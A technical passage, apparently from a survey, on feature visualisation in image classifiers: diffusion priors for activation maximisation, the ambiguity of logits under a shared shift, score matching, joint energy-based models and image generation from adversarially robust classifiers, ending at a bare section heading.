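In a blinded test, raters saw four images at a time for each of 100 random features and scored from 1 to 4 how clearly the images shared a concept. The four human raters gave the diffusion images an average of about 2.9, and gave images from MACO, a gradient-ascent method that works on pixels, about 2. All four scored the diffusion images higher, but the margins varied widely. One rater averaged 2.90 for diffusion and 2.77 for MACO, while another averaged 3.57 and 1.02. The test doesn't measure whether the feature responds to the concept people see.

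The prior doesn't make every unit look meaningful. When the researchers used the same sampler on 100 individual neurons, the language model GPT-5.4 gave the images an average score of 2.24, compared with 2.90 for the sparse features. The researchers suggest this is because single neurons often mix several concepts.

Other methods search for a text prompt. *DEXTER* (2025) optimises a prompt for Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, so that the resulting image strongly activates chosen neurons. This limits the search to images that a prompt can describe. Zhou and colleagues, who have a competing method, tried *DEXTER* on one feature that seemed to respond to wing-like patterns. It reached an activation of only 1.4, while the other methods reached about 15. This is a single result, but prompt search could plausibly fail in this way on patterns that are hard to put into words.

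*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) uses gradient ascent to visualise features inside a diffusion model itself. It searches the model's compressed latent space, adds noise matched to the model's schedule, and applies several regularisers. The search starts from an image already steered towards the feature, which acts as a further prior.

### The cost of a natural-looking image

A stronger prior makes the images more natural but less informative about the network. Suppose 5% of the images in a prior show dogs, and grass appears in 60% of the dog images and 20% of the others. If a unit responds only to dogs, strong guidance produces almost only dog images, and about 60% of them contain grass, compared with 22% without guidance. The grass comes entirely from the prior, but a researcher could easily conclude that the unit responds to it. If L2 decay were the only prior, nothing in the objective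 would favour grass.

Zhou and colleagues added a term that rewarded agreement with a text prompt describing a great white shark. As they increased its weight, the images changed drastically, but the feature's activation stayed between about 16 and 18. Images with nearly the same activation can therefore show very different things, and the prior or the prompt determines which of them the researcher sees.

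They also replaced the ImageNet prior with a diffusion model trained only on faces. One automatic measure of image quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48, and another hardly changed. The images still scored higher than MACO's on both measures, although most of the 100 features presumably have nothing to do with faces. These measures give higher scores to natural-looking images but don't assess whether an image explains the feature.

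Increasing the guidance weakens the prior but also changes the result. For one feature, weakly activating images mostly showed the green surface and lines of a tennis court, while strongly activating ones reliably contained a tennis ball. Someone who looked only at the strongest images would probably call it a ball feature and miss the court.

A natural-image prior can also hide real behaviour. If a classifier confidently labels a patch of static a bell pepper, a sampler restricted to photographs will never reveal it. Zhou and colleagues accept that their prior may miss evidence that matters to the model but doesn't look natural. But even a strong prior doesn't always exclude unnatural images. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced the classifier with a captioning network, some images that scored highly for a caption were again unrecognisable.

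## Whether the implied density reflects what the classifier computes

Researchers add an image prior to a classifier, but the classifier's logits already contain a prior of their own, which ordinary training does not determine. Srinivas and Fleuret argue against interpreting logits on this basis.

Take any function g(x) that returns one number for each image, and add it to every logit:

f_c(x) → f_c(x) + g(x)

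Adding the same function g(x) to every logit leaves the differences between the logits unchanged, so the new network gives every image the same class probabilities and training loss as the old one. But it changes the gradient of each logit by ∇g(x) and multiplies the implied density of each class by exp(g(x)). Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that a single logit and its gradient mean nothing on their own. Grathwohl and colleagues use this spare degree of freedom to model the images.

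This freedom allows the images to have any positive density q(x). Choosing g(x) = log q(x) − LSE(x) makes p(x) equal to q(x) and the density of class c proportional to p(c | x)·q(x). Nguyen and colleagues sample from this product of classifier and prior, so adding g to the logits amounts to changing the prior. Alternatively, one can choose g to give one class any positive density, such as one that makes a photograph of a teapot the most probable "dog". That choice fixes the densities of the other classes, because the ratio exp(f_i(x))/exp(f_j(x)) is the same for every g. A classifier therefore determines only the ratios between the class densities at each image, up to constant factors.

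### Two Gaussian classes on a line

Suppose each input is a single number x, and two equally common classes have normal distributions with variance 1 and means μ and −μ. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the first class is

p(1 | x) = 1 / [1 + exp(−2μx)]

Any pair of logits whose difference is 2μx gives this classifier. The table shows three such pairs for μ = 2.

| Logit of class 1 | Logit of class 2 | Gradient ascent on class 1 |
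|---|---|---|
| −½(x − 2)² | −½(x + 2)² | stops at 2, the class mean |
| 2x | −2x | never stops |
| 2x − ½(x + 10)² | −2x − ½(x + 10)² | stops at −8 |

The first two pairs are the squared-distance and linear logits from Bridle's example, apart from constants. The third pair gives class 1 a proper normal density with mean −8 and variance 1, and a correct Langevin sampler would draw from it with no sign of a problem. But at −8, the density's peak, the classifier gives class 1 a probability of about 10⁻¹⁴, so the image that maximises a logit can be one that the network almost certainly assigns to a different class.

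With a Gaussian prior of standard deviation σ, ascent on the second pair stops at 2σ². This is the class mean only if σ = 1, and the classifier gives no basis for choosing that value. If the classes instead had means ±8 and variance 4, the best classifier would output the same probabilities as before. So no method that uses only the class probabilities can recover the class means.

### The shift in a trained network

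Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, made such a shift in VGG19, a standard ImageNet classifier. They summed the activations at the top left corner of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10, and added the result to all thousand logits. They then applied Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to make a heatmap of the image regions that matter for a class.

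Heatmaps computed from gradients of the logits lit up in the top left corner for the altered network, whether the class was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog. The alteration didn't change heatmaps computed from gradients of the softmax probabilities. Lerma and Lucas didn't test activation maximisation, but it also uses the gradient of the logit, so ascent on the altered network would presumably fill the top left corner with whatever activates those units.

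Lerma and Lucas also show that further training would not remove the added term, because the loss depends only on the probabilities and its derivative with respect to that term is therefore zero. An engineer monitoring the accuracy or the loss would not detect the term.

### Score matching

The gradients of logits often highlight sensible parts of an image, which is puzzling if they can be arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret propose that ordinary training happens to bring the implied density of each class close to the true density of its images. They tested this by improving or worsening the match and observing the effect on the gradients.

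To improve it they used score matching, which Aapo Hyvärinen introduced in 2005. The aim is to make the model's score agree with the score of the data, by minimising

J = average over the data of ½‖∇ log p_model(x) − ∇ log p_data(x)‖²

The partition function does not appear, but the score of the data does, and it is unknown. Integration by parts removes it. For a single pixel, write s(x) for the model's score. Expanding the square gives ½s(x)², a term that doesn't depend on the model, and the cross term −∫ p_data·s·(log p_data)′ dx. Since p_data·(log p_data)′ is the derivative of p_data, the cross term equals +∫ p_data·s′ dx, provided that p_data·s vanishes far from the origin. So

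J = average over the data of [s′(x) + ½s(x)²] + constant

We can test this on data with mean 0 and variance v, using a model with score −kx. The average is −k + ½k²v, which is smallest at k = 1/v, where the model's score is that of a normal density with variance v. Adding g(x) to every logit changes J but not the usual training loss, so score matching constrains g.

For an image, s′ becomes the sum of the logit's second derivatives over all pixels, known as the Hessian trace. Computing it exactly is slow. Srinivas and Fleuret estimate it from the average change in the logit when they add a little noise v of standard deviation σ:

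Hessian trace ≈ (2/σ²)·average of [f_c(x + v) − f_c(x)]

Score matching therefore favours a logit that falls when noise is added to a real image, and its other term penalises steep gradients. In a ReLU network the second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, so Srinivas and Fleuret used softplus units, a smooth version of ReLUs. Training collapsed at first, because a model can lower J without limit by placing an infinitely narrow spike at each training image. Adding noise to the images, the usual fix, did not help, but a small penalty on the squared Hessian trace did.

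### The CIFAR-100 experiment

Srinivas and Fleuret trained four versions of an 18-layer ResNet image classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The first version used the ordinary loss. The second added score matching. The third, "anti-score-matching", rewarded a high Hessian trace up to a limit, to spoil the density. The fourth penalised only the squared norm of the logit's gradient.

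They then started from random images, ran gradient ascent on the logits, and gave the resulting images to a separately trained classifier. The GAN-test score is the share of these images that the classifier assigned to the intended class. It measures the quality of the images but not their variety.

| Training | Test accuracy | GAN-test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
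| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Gradient-norm penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |

None of the maximising images looked realistic, but those from the score-matched and gradient-norm models were smoother and less noisy. Score matching improved the images but lowered accuracy by 5.8 points, while anti-score-matching ruined them and lowered accuracy by less. Image quality therefore doesn't follow from how well a network classifies.

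Srinivas and Fleuret also compared the density of real images with and without added noise, using the ratio exp(f_c(x + v) − f_c(x)). The ordinary network gave the noisy images higher densities than the real ones. With anti-score-matching, the density rose even more steeply as noise increased, while the other two models tolerated more noise.

If the images x come from a density p, the average of p(x + v)/p(x) is the integral of p(x + v), which is at most 1. The ordinary network's average is above 1, so its implied density is wrong even close to the photographs. Some directions of its gradient may still be right, but a close match with the data is an unlikely explanation for the gradients of ordinary networks.

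Another test set the pixels with the smallest gradients to the image's mean value and measured how much accuracy remained. If the gradients identify unimportant pixels correctly, accuracy should fall little. The score-matched and gradient-norm models did best and the anti-score-matched model did worst. The ranking was the same when all four models' gradients were used to choose which pixels to remove for the ordinary network. The score-matched network's gradients even worked better for this than the ordinary network's own. This suggests that the test partly measures how well a gradient map separates object from background, which needn't depend on the network being explained.

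### Why the gradient penalty did so well

Srinivas and Fleuret were surprised that the gradient-norm model did best. Its penalty is only the second of the two terms in the score-matching objective. Minimising that term alone would make every logit constant and the implied density flat, so the penalty doesn't itself fit a density to data. Srinivas and Fleuret infer that such a model must learn the density implicitly, but don't explain why.

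A simpler possibility is that score matching improves the images mainly by making the logits less sensitive to small changes in the input, which the gradient penalty also does. The experiment can't separate this explanation from theirs, since each intervention changed both the smoothness of the logits and the fit of the density. It shows that the density and the gradients tend to improve together, but not that a better density causes better gradients.

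The size of the lead also depends on tuning. In an appendix, Srinivas and Fleuret report results for 20 settings of the two score-matching penalties. Two settings beat the gradient-norm model's GAN-test score, and the better of them reached 85.64% with an accuracy of 75.37%. Seven scored below the ordinary network, including one that scored 40.72% but still had an accuracy of 71.37%. The gradient-norm model's figure comes from a single setting, so it is uncertain which method scores higher. The gradient-norm method has no density term, yet its score is close enough to that of score matching to weaken the hypothesis.

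In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) develop the simpler explanation. They assume that photographs lie near a manifold, a curved surface of low dimension in the space of images. Moving along the surface turns one plausible photograph into another, while moving off it adds something like static. They prove that, for small noise, a model is insensitive to changes off the surface exactly to the extent that its gradients lie along it.

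A gradient penalty discourages sensitivity along the surface and off it equally. But a classifier needs some sensitivity along the surface to tell the classes apart, and none off it. Training can therefore remove the off-surface sensitivity with little effect on classification, and the remaining gradient looks like a change one might see in a photograph. This would explain the gradient-norm model's success without appeal to a learned density.

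They tested the idea with ResNets on CIFAR-10, using several ways of making the models more robust, including adversarial training. As they strengthened the penalties, sensitivity off the surface fell first, while sensitivity along it stayed roughly constant. With very strong penalties, sensitivity along the surface fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply. They also measured the visual similarity between the gradients and the score of a diffusion model, and found that it peaked at an intermediate level of robustness. Models with little or no penalty were more sensitive off the surface than along it, so the gradients of ordinary networks are less structured than the 2020 hypothesis assumed.

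Even if a classifier's gradients resemble a diffusion model's score, the implied density may be wrong. Srinivas and colleagues analyse the gradients of class probabilities, which don't change when every logit is shifted by the same amount. They show that an ideal classifier's gradients lie only along the parts of the image that carry information about the class, which they call the signal, whereas the score of a class density also has components along the rest of the image.

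We can see the difference by adding a second number to the two-Gaussian example, with the same standard normal distribution in both classes. Ascent on the true log-density moves this number to 0, but ascent on the class probability doesn't change it. In a similar experiment, Srinivas and colleagues added the letter "A" to images of handwritten digits. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and this difference was much larger in a robust network.

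They acknowledge gaps in their account. They have not fully proved that robust training makes deep networks insensitive off the surface, and the diffusion model's score is only a stand-in for the gradient of an ideal classifier.

### Objectives that a shift cannot change

The most direct reply to the shift argument is to maximise the log-probability log p(c | x) instead of the logit, because adding g(x) to every logit changes neither the log-probability nor its gradient. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, generally favour probabilities over logits because the training loss depends on the probabilities. They make an exception for methods that fail when gradients are very small, because the gradient of a probability becomes very small when the prediction is confident.

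A related objective avoids that problem. The log-odds of a class are

log [p(c | x) / (1 − p(c | x))] = f_c(x) − log Σ_{j≠c} exp(f_j(x))

The shift cancels here too. The gradient of the log-odds points in the same direction as the gradient of the log-probability, but it lacks the factor 1 − p(c | x), which shrinks towards zero as confidence grows. In the two-Gaussian example, the gradient of the log-probability is about 0.0013 at x = 2, while the gradient of the log-odds is 4 everywhere.

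The choice between logits and probabilities also matters in unmodified networks. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated a 2022 experiment on nine pretrained ImageNet classifiers. They changed each pixel by at most 0.003, on a scale from 0 to 1, following the sign of a gradient. Using the logit's gradient raised the class's logit, while using the gradient of the log-odds raised the class's probability and the network's accuracy. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) nevertheless describes the choice as still debated and notes that most heatmap methods use logits.

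This immunity also means that the log-probability contains no information about p(x), so a sampler that uses it needs a separate prior. In the two-Gaussian example, ascent on the log-probability moves x towards infinity, ever more slowly. The ascent can show us something about the classifier, but not what a typical member of the class looks like.

Even gradients of the loss can be misleading because, as Srinivas and Fleuret point out, adding a small, rapid ripple ε·sin(mx) changes the loss by at most ε but its gradient by up to εm. For ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the gradient can change by 10. Gradient ascent would probably stop at a nearby crest. A Langevin sampler at T = 1 with small enough steps would be almost unaffected, because the ripple multiplies the unnormalised density by at most about 1.001. At T = 0.00005, which one published sampler uses, the same ripple makes the density at a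 crest about 10¹⁷ times that in a trough.

### What training does to the mean logit

A different reply accepts that the shift is possible but denies that it happens in trained networks. In most classifiers the last layer is linear, so the logit of class j is

f_j(x) = w_j·h(x) + b_j

where h(x) is the list of activations in the layer below. For an image whose correct class is c, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to w_j is (p_j − y_j)·h(x), where y_j is 1 for class c and 0 for the others. Both the p_j and the y_j add up to 1, so the gradients for all the classes add up to zero.

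*Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) derives this for language models, which also end in a linear layer and a softmax. The paper shows that stochastic gradient descent, with or without momentum, therefore changes the individual vectors w_j but not their mean.

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The loss doesn't counteract this for the mean vector, so the mean decays towards zero. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005, for example, each step multiplies it by 0.99995, and after 100,000 steps less than 1% of it is left. Even without weight decay, the mean is small if the initial vectors are random and independent. For a thousand classes, its norm is about 3% of a single initial vector's norm. The mean of the biases b_j may remain, but it is constant, so it doesn't affect the gradient with respect to the image.

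The average of the K logits then no longer depends on the image. Since f_j(x) = log p(j | x) + LSE(x), subtracting the average from the logit of class i gives

f_i(x) = log p(i | x) − (1/K)·Σ_j log p(j | x) + constant

The right-hand side contains only the classifier's probabilities, so in a network trained this way, the logit is a function of what the classifier computes, and training has removed the freedom to add g(x). Weight decay would also slowly remove the connection that Lerma and Lucas added if its strength were a trainable weight.

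Eriksson and colleagues' results fit this argument. In a network fine-tuned to recognise 200 species of bird, they found that heatmaps based on the logit looked extremely similar to heatmaps based on the logit minus the average of the other classes' logits. A large function g(x) shared by all the logits would have appeared in the first kind of heatmap and cancelled in the second. They had trained the network using gradient descent with momentum and weight decay, as the argument requires. The comparison was visual and covered one network, so it supports the argument only modestly.

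The argument has several limits:

- The popular optimiser Adam scales each weight's step by the typical size of its gradients, so the steps for different classes no longer cancel. In Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk's language models, the norm of the mean vector reached 63% to 82% of the average norm of the individual vectors. A modified Adam that uses one common scale for all classes kept it between 1% and 3%. They trace the drift to differences in how often words occur, so it may be smaller for image classes of equal size.
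- Penalties on the logits themselves, including score matching, do not depend on the probabilities alone and can move the mean.
- Rounding errors can break the cancellation. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, show that in 32-bit arithmetic the gradient for the correct class rounds to zero once its logit exceeds the log-sum-exp of the others by about 16.6, while the other gradients remain positive. In the 16-bit format bfloat16 this happens at about 5.5. *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) describes the resulting breakdown of the zero-sum rule for the mean weight vector. The leftover gradient is tiny in 32-bit arithmetic, but Adam can magnify it.

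Subtracting the mean logit after training avoids all of these. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, do this during training by subtracting the mean vector from every w_j, which leaves the probabilities and the loss unchanged. They do it to keep the logits from growing out of control, which weight decay alone helped only weakly to prevent. *A Boundary-Layer Mechanism for One-Third Scaling in Online Softmax Classification* (2026) also uses centred logits, since the mean has no effect on softmax training.

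The centred logit is well defined, but it isn't the log-density of a class. For a perfect classifier, the centred logit of class i equals log p(x | i) minus the average of log p(x | j) over all classes, plus a constant. It is therefore highest where class i is much more probable than the others on average, even if such images are rare. In the two-Gaussian example, centring turns all three pairs of logits into 2x and −2x, so the pairs agree, but ascent never stops because neither logit has a maximum.

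The average also gives very unlikely classes as much weight as likely ones. Suppose a classifier with a thousand classes assigns a probability of almost one half to each of two dog breeds and 10⁻⁶ to each of the other 998 classes. If a change to the image lowers those 998 probabilities to 10⁻¹², the centred logits of both breeds rise by almost 14, although their probabilities barely change. Activation maximisation on a logit may therefore show what distinguishes dogs from aeroplanes and teapots, but not what distinguishes one breed from the other.

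### Rescaling hidden units

Hidden units escape the shift argument. Adding g(x) to one unit's activation changes the input to the next layer, and the softmax generally doesn't remove the effect. But a ReLU network allows another change that leaves its output intact. For any positive number α,

max(0, α·u) = α·max(0, u)

We can therefore multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by α and divide its outgoing weights by α. The network still computes the same function, but the unit's activation changes from a(x) to α·a(x). The density exp(a(x)/T)·q(x) then becomes exp(α·a(x)/T)·q(x), which is the original density at temperature T/α.

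Rescaling has a milder effect than the shift. It doesn't change which of two images excites the unit more, so without a prior the peaks stay where they are. With a prior, the peaks can move, because rescaling changes the balance between the unit and the prior. For a linear region with gradient w and a white-noise prior of standard deviation σ, the peak moves from σ²w to ασ²w, which changes the pattern's contrast but not its shape. For a non-linear unit or a learned prior, the shape can change too. The identity does not hold for softplus units, so Srinivas and Fleuret's networks can't be rescaled in exactly this way.

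Weight decay again selects one of the equivalent networks, the one in which a unit's incoming and outgoing weights have equal norms, because the sum of their squares is then smallest. But this preference concerns the size of the weights and gives no reason to treat a(x) as a log-density at T = 1.

Researchers can make the density independent of α by setting T proportional to the standard deviation of the unit's activation over a fixed set of images, because rescaling then multiplies the activation and T by the same factor. They still have to choose the constant of proportionality, and the network's output provides no basis for preferring one value to another.

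## Training methods that bring the implied density closer to the data

Gradient ascent on an ordinary classifier usually produces noise, but on some specially trained classifiers it produces recognisable objects. Grathwohl and colleagues compared three networks on CIFAR-10, starting from noise and changing the image until the network's probability for "car" exceeded 0.9. The ordinary network's image was still unstructured noise. The adversarially trained network's image had some structure but was not realistic. The third network, which they had trained partly as a density model, produced images with visible parts of cars.

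### What ordinary training leaves out

To see what an ordinary classifier lacks, we can compare its training with training that fits a density. Write ∂ for the derivative with respect to the network's weights, since ∇ always refers to the image. The log-density of an image is LSE(x) − log Z, and Z depends on the weights. Differentiating log Z gives an average of ∂LSE over images drawn from the model's own density, so

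∂ log p(x) = ∂LSE(x) − average over model samples x̂ of ∂LSE(x̂)

A training step in this direction raises the log-sum-exp of the logits on real images and lowers it on images sampled from the model's current density. If the samples have the same distribution as the data, the two effects cancel on average and the density stops changing.

For an image with its label, the corresponding gradient is

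∂ log p(x, y) = ∂f_y(x) − average over model samples (x̂, ŷ) of ∂f_ŷ(x̂)

In *A Unified Contrastive Energy-Based Model for Understanding the Generative Ability*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) replace the sampled images x̂ in this formula with real ones and keep drawing the labels ŷ from the classifier. The result is ∂f_y(x) − Σ_j p(j | x)·∂f_j(x), which equals ∂ log p(y | x), the gradient that ordinary training follows. Ordinary training is therefore density training under the assumption that the model's samples already look like photographs. It needs no sampler, so it takes much less compute, but it never lowers the logits on images of static.

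### The joint energy-based model

Grathwohl's network, the joint energy-based model or JEM, puts the sampler back. Its objective splits the log-density of a labelled image into two parts:

log p(x, y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x)

The network computes the first part exactly, as in any classifier. Only the second part needs samples, and a sampler that runs for a limited number of steps gives a biased gradient. Grathwohl and colleagues chose this split to keep the bias out of the classification term. Each training iteration has five steps:

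1. Take a batch of labelled images and compute the usual classification loss.
2. Choose starting images x̂ for the sampler. Each comes from a replay buffer, a store of 10,000 images left by earlier chains, or, with a probability of 5%, from uniform noise.
3. Run 20 sampling steps that raise LSE(x̂), at the very low temperature calculated earlier.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the classification loss plus LSE(x̂) − LSE(x), where x is a real image.
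5. Put the new x̂ back in the buffer.

The fourth step constrains the shift g(x) that can be added to all the logits. Adding g(x) changes LSE(x̂) − LSE(x) by g(x̂) − g(x), so training now favours a g that is high on photographs and low on the sampler's images.

The buffer saves time by reducing the number of sampling steps, each of which takes about as much computation as one iteration of ordinary training. Without the buffer, the researchers needed at least 80 steps per iteration for training to be at all stable. The buffer reduced this to 20 but made training less stable. Occasionally a chain in the buffer reaches an energy even higher than that of random noise. This one image then produces a training gradient orders of magnitude larger than the rest of the batch does, and the network diverges. Limiting the size of the gradients or ignoring such images did not solve the problem without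 harming the results. The researchers instead lowered the learning rate, doubled the number of sampling steps, or went back to a saved copy of the network and continued with a different random seed.

The table compares their CIFAR-10 results with those of other models. SNGAN is a GAN, and NCSN is an early relative of diffusion models.

| Model | Accuracy | Inception score (higher is better) | Fréchet Inception Distance (lower is better) |
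|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 95.8% | – | – |
| JEM | 92.9% | 8.76 | 38.4 |
| JEM fitted to log p(x given y) + log p(y) | 30.1% | 6.36 | 61.8 |
| Du and Mordatch | 49.1% | 8.3 | 37.9 |
| SNGAN | – | 8.59 | 25.5 |
| NCSN | – | 8.91 | 25.3 |

The density term lowers accuracy by less than the 2.9-point gap suggests, because the ordinary classifier used batch normalisation, which rescales activations using statistics of the training batch, and JEM did not. Without batch normalisation, the ordinary classifier's accuracy is 93.6%, only 0.7 points above JEM's. On CIFAR-100, where both networks had the same architecture, JEM's accuracy was 2 points lower (72.2% against 74.2%). The third row supports the choice of objective, because the same kind of network classified very poorly when the researchers fitted the density of images within each class.

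The Inception score of 8.76 is inflated because it was computed on only the 10% of generated images to which the network gave the highest class probabilities, and the score is higher for images that a classifier labels confidently. Without this selection, the score was about 7.8. A different implementation of the score gave 7.13. The Fréchet Inception Distance was much worse than for both specialised generators.

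JEM also assigns higher density to plain pictures. Within a class, the generated images with the highest log p(x) had a centred object on a white background, while those with the lowest had colourful backgrounds. The 100 most probable images overall were all cars. So even though JEM's density is trained, the images near its peaks are unrepresentative of the data, as in the models of photographs described earlier.

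### Images from a robust classifier

Adversarial training pursues a different aim, which is to stop small changes to an image from altering the classifier's answer. For each training image, an attack searches for the small change δ that raises the loss L most, and training then reduces the loss on the altered image:

minimise over the weights: average over the data of max L(x + δ, y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

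Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, found that a robust classifier can generate images without a separate image model. For ImageNet they trained a standard 50-layer ResNet with ε = 3, using seven gradient steps for each attack. To generate an image of a class, they fitted a normal distribution to the pixels of that class's training photographs and sampled a starting image from it, which has roughly the right colours and a blurry layout. They then took 60 gradient steps to raise log p(y | x), keeping the image within a distance of 40 of the starting image.

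This is activation maximisation at zero temperature, and all the variety comes from the starting images, which also act as a prior. A photograph of the size they used has 150,528 pixel values between 0 and 1, so a distance of 40 corresponds to a typical change of only about 0.10 per value, and much of the starting image's colour and coarse layout can survive. But 40 is 13 times the size of the changes used in training, so the training objective doesn't guarantee sensible gradients at that distance.

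On ImageNet the images had an Inception score of 259.0, above the 233.1 of BigGAN, a leading generator of the time, and below the 331.9 of real photographs. But their Fréchet Inception Distance was 36.0, worse than BigGAN's 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues explain the mismatch by noting that each image is in effect an adversarial example, optimised to make one classifier confident. Such images often make other classifiers confident too, and the Inception score measures that confidence. On CIFAR-10 the images had an Inception score of only 7.5, against 9.22 for BigGAN.

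The ImageNet classifier behind these pictures was only 45% accurate, which is further evidence that image quality doesn't follow from accuracy. The method also works for hidden units. The researchers added grass or sky to photographs by maximising a single activation in the last hidden layer and penalising changes outside a chosen region.

Robust training doesn't ensure that the pictures show the object named by the label. One robust classifier, trained only to distinguish horses from zebras, failed to turn zebras into plausible horses. It appeared to associate "horse" with blue sky.

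### An energy account of adversarial training

Why should resistance to small changes make a classifier generate images? Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, start by rewriting the classification loss. The energy of an image with its label is E(x, y) = −f_y(x), and the energy of the image alone is E(x) = −LSE(x). The loss is then

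L(x, y) = −log p(y | x) = −f_y(x) + LSE(x) = E(x, y) − E(x)

An attack can raise this loss by raising E(x, y), and the weight update that follows can lower E(x, y) again. Zhu and colleagues measured both changes over 50 passes through CIFAR-10. On average, the attack raised E(x, y) and the weight update lowered it at the altered image, while the update's effect on E(x) fluctuated around zero. They conclude that adversarial training makes E(x, y) low and flat around real images, so a search that lowers the energy tends to end near them. In an ordinary network, they found a steep slope around a real image, with the low-energy region off to one side. That result comes from two random directions around a single photograph.

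Adversarial training can't determine the energies themselves, because the attack and the weight update depend only on the difference between the two energies, and adding the same amount to every logit leaves that difference unchanged. If E(x, y) falls in practice, this must be partly due to how the optimiser divides the change among the logits. For example, an optimiser that keeps the mean logit fixed will usually reduce the loss by raising the correct logit.

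Zhu and colleagues tested their account by replacing the attack with random noise. They trained otherwise ordinary classifiers on images with Gaussian noise of 8, 16 or 24 grey levels out of 255, and generated pictures from each. At 8, the objects were hard to recognise. At 16, the shape of a ship was visible, and at 24, some cars, birds and ships were recognisable. The classifiers had almost the same accuracy on clean images. The researchers interpret noise as an attack that raises the energy only sometimes, by chance, and so must be stronger to have the same effect. The result fits their account, but also any other in which insensitivity to small changes improves the gradients.

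They also propose joint energy adversarial training (JEAT). Its attack raises E(x, y) directly, and its loss includes JEM's log p(x) term. The last column below gives the score-matching objective J for the logits, without its unknown constant. Lower values mean a closer match with the data.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Inception score | Fréchet Inception Distance | Score-matching objective |
|---|---|---|---|
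| Ordinary | – | – | 6.97 |
| Adversarial | 7.50 | 60.90 | 2.83 |
| JEM | 8.66 | 38.40 | 0.330 |
| JEAT | 8.80 | 38.24 | 0.023 |

The rise from 7.50 to 8.80 is weak evidence for the energy account, because JEAT includes JEM's sampler and JEM alone scores 8.66 in the same table (8.76 in Grathwohl's paper).

In the last column, a network whose logits did not depend on the image would score exactly 0, since its gradients and second derivatives would all be zero. A perfect match with the data would score below 0; in the single-pixel example the best value was −1/(2v). All four networks score above 0, so by this measure they fit the data worse than a completely flat density. This is probably because the second-derivative term vanishes almost everywhere in a ReLU network, which leaves half the squared length of the gradient. The column would then show that the logits became flatter around real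 images, which is part of the account, but not that they came to match the data.

### Adversarial steps and Langevin steps

Wang's account goes further and treats adversarial training as a biased way of fitting the joint density. It compares one step of the attack with one step of Langevin sampling from p(x):

Attack: x̂' = x̂ + η·∇LSE(x̂) − η·∇f_y(x̂)

Langevin: x̂' = x̂ + η·∇LSE(x̂) + √(2η)·z

The update steps of the adversarial attack and the Langevin sampler both contain the gradient of LSE, the log-sum-exp of the classifier's logits, which is the gradient of log p(x). The attack starts from a photograph and has an extra term that pushes the image away from its true class, while the sampler starts from noise and adds random noise at each step. Wang and colleagues therefore regard adversarial examples as biased samples from the model.

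The gradient term of a Langevin step always raises the implied density, but an attack step can lower it, because the attack's extra term can outweigh the term the two steps share. Suppose there are two classes, the classifier gives the true one a probability p, and the gradients of the two logits are perpendicular and equally long. The attack then changes log p(x) at a rate proportional to (1 − p)(1 − 2p). This rate is negative whenever p is above one half, so the attack lowers the implied density of the image as long as the classifier still gets it right, and raises it only after the answer has changed.

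The weight updates differ as well. JEM lowers the log-sum-exp of the logits on the sampler's images, whereas adversarial training tends to raise the correct logit on the attack's images. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) gives adversarial samples as an example of low-density images, to which an energy-based model should assign high energy. According to Zhu, adversarial training lowers the energy E(x, y) of those same images. The two descriptions concern different energies, so the shared term connects the methods only loosely.

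Wang's own derivation makes it possible to say exactly what adversarial training omits. For a real image x with label y, and a generated image x̂ with label ŷ, the gradient that fits the joint density splits into

∂f_y(x) − ∂f_ŷ(x̂) = [∂f_y(x) − ∂f_y(x̂)] + [∂f_y(x̂) − ∂f_ŷ(x̂)]

The second bracket, averaged over the classifier's labels for x̂, is ∂ log p(y | x̂), which adversarial training follows. Standard adversarial training omits the first bracket, the term that would determine p(x). Only the first bracket compares a real image with a generated one, so it is the only part that a common shift of the logits can affect.

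To restore some of it, the researchers added a penalty on (f_y(x) − f_y(x̂))². In an 18-layer ResNet this raised accuracy under attack from 52.2% to 55.2% and lowered accuracy on clean images from 83.7% to 81.5%. They report this test for robustness only. Their comparison of generated images uses Santurkar's CIFAR-10 network, trained without the penalty, and varies the direction of ascent:

| Direction of the update | Inception score | Fréchet Inception Distance |
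|---|---|---|
| ∇f_y − ∇LSE (the log-probability) | 9.26 | 56.72 |
| ∇f_y (the logit) | 9.77 | 56.26 |
| ∇f_y + ∇LSE | 9.80 | 55.91 |

The logit did better than the log-probability, and Zhu and colleagues also found that it produced better images. Zhu and Wang explain this differently. Zhu suspects that E(x) adds noise unrelated to the label because training hasn't fitted it. Wang argues that maximising the log-probability pushes the image towards low p(x), so reversing the sign of the LSE term should help further. Reversing it improved the result by only 0.03, which is too little to decide between the two explanations.

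The sampler's settings appear to matter more than the direction it follows. Santurkar's published Inception score for the same network, also obtained by following the log-probability, was 7.5 rather than 9.26. A high Inception score is again weak evidence of realism. DDPM, a diffusion model, has a similar Inception score of 9.46 but a Fréchet Inception Distance of 3.17. Wang's group found that its own images had realistic overall structure but shared visible local artefacts.

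### Recognisable images without adversarial training

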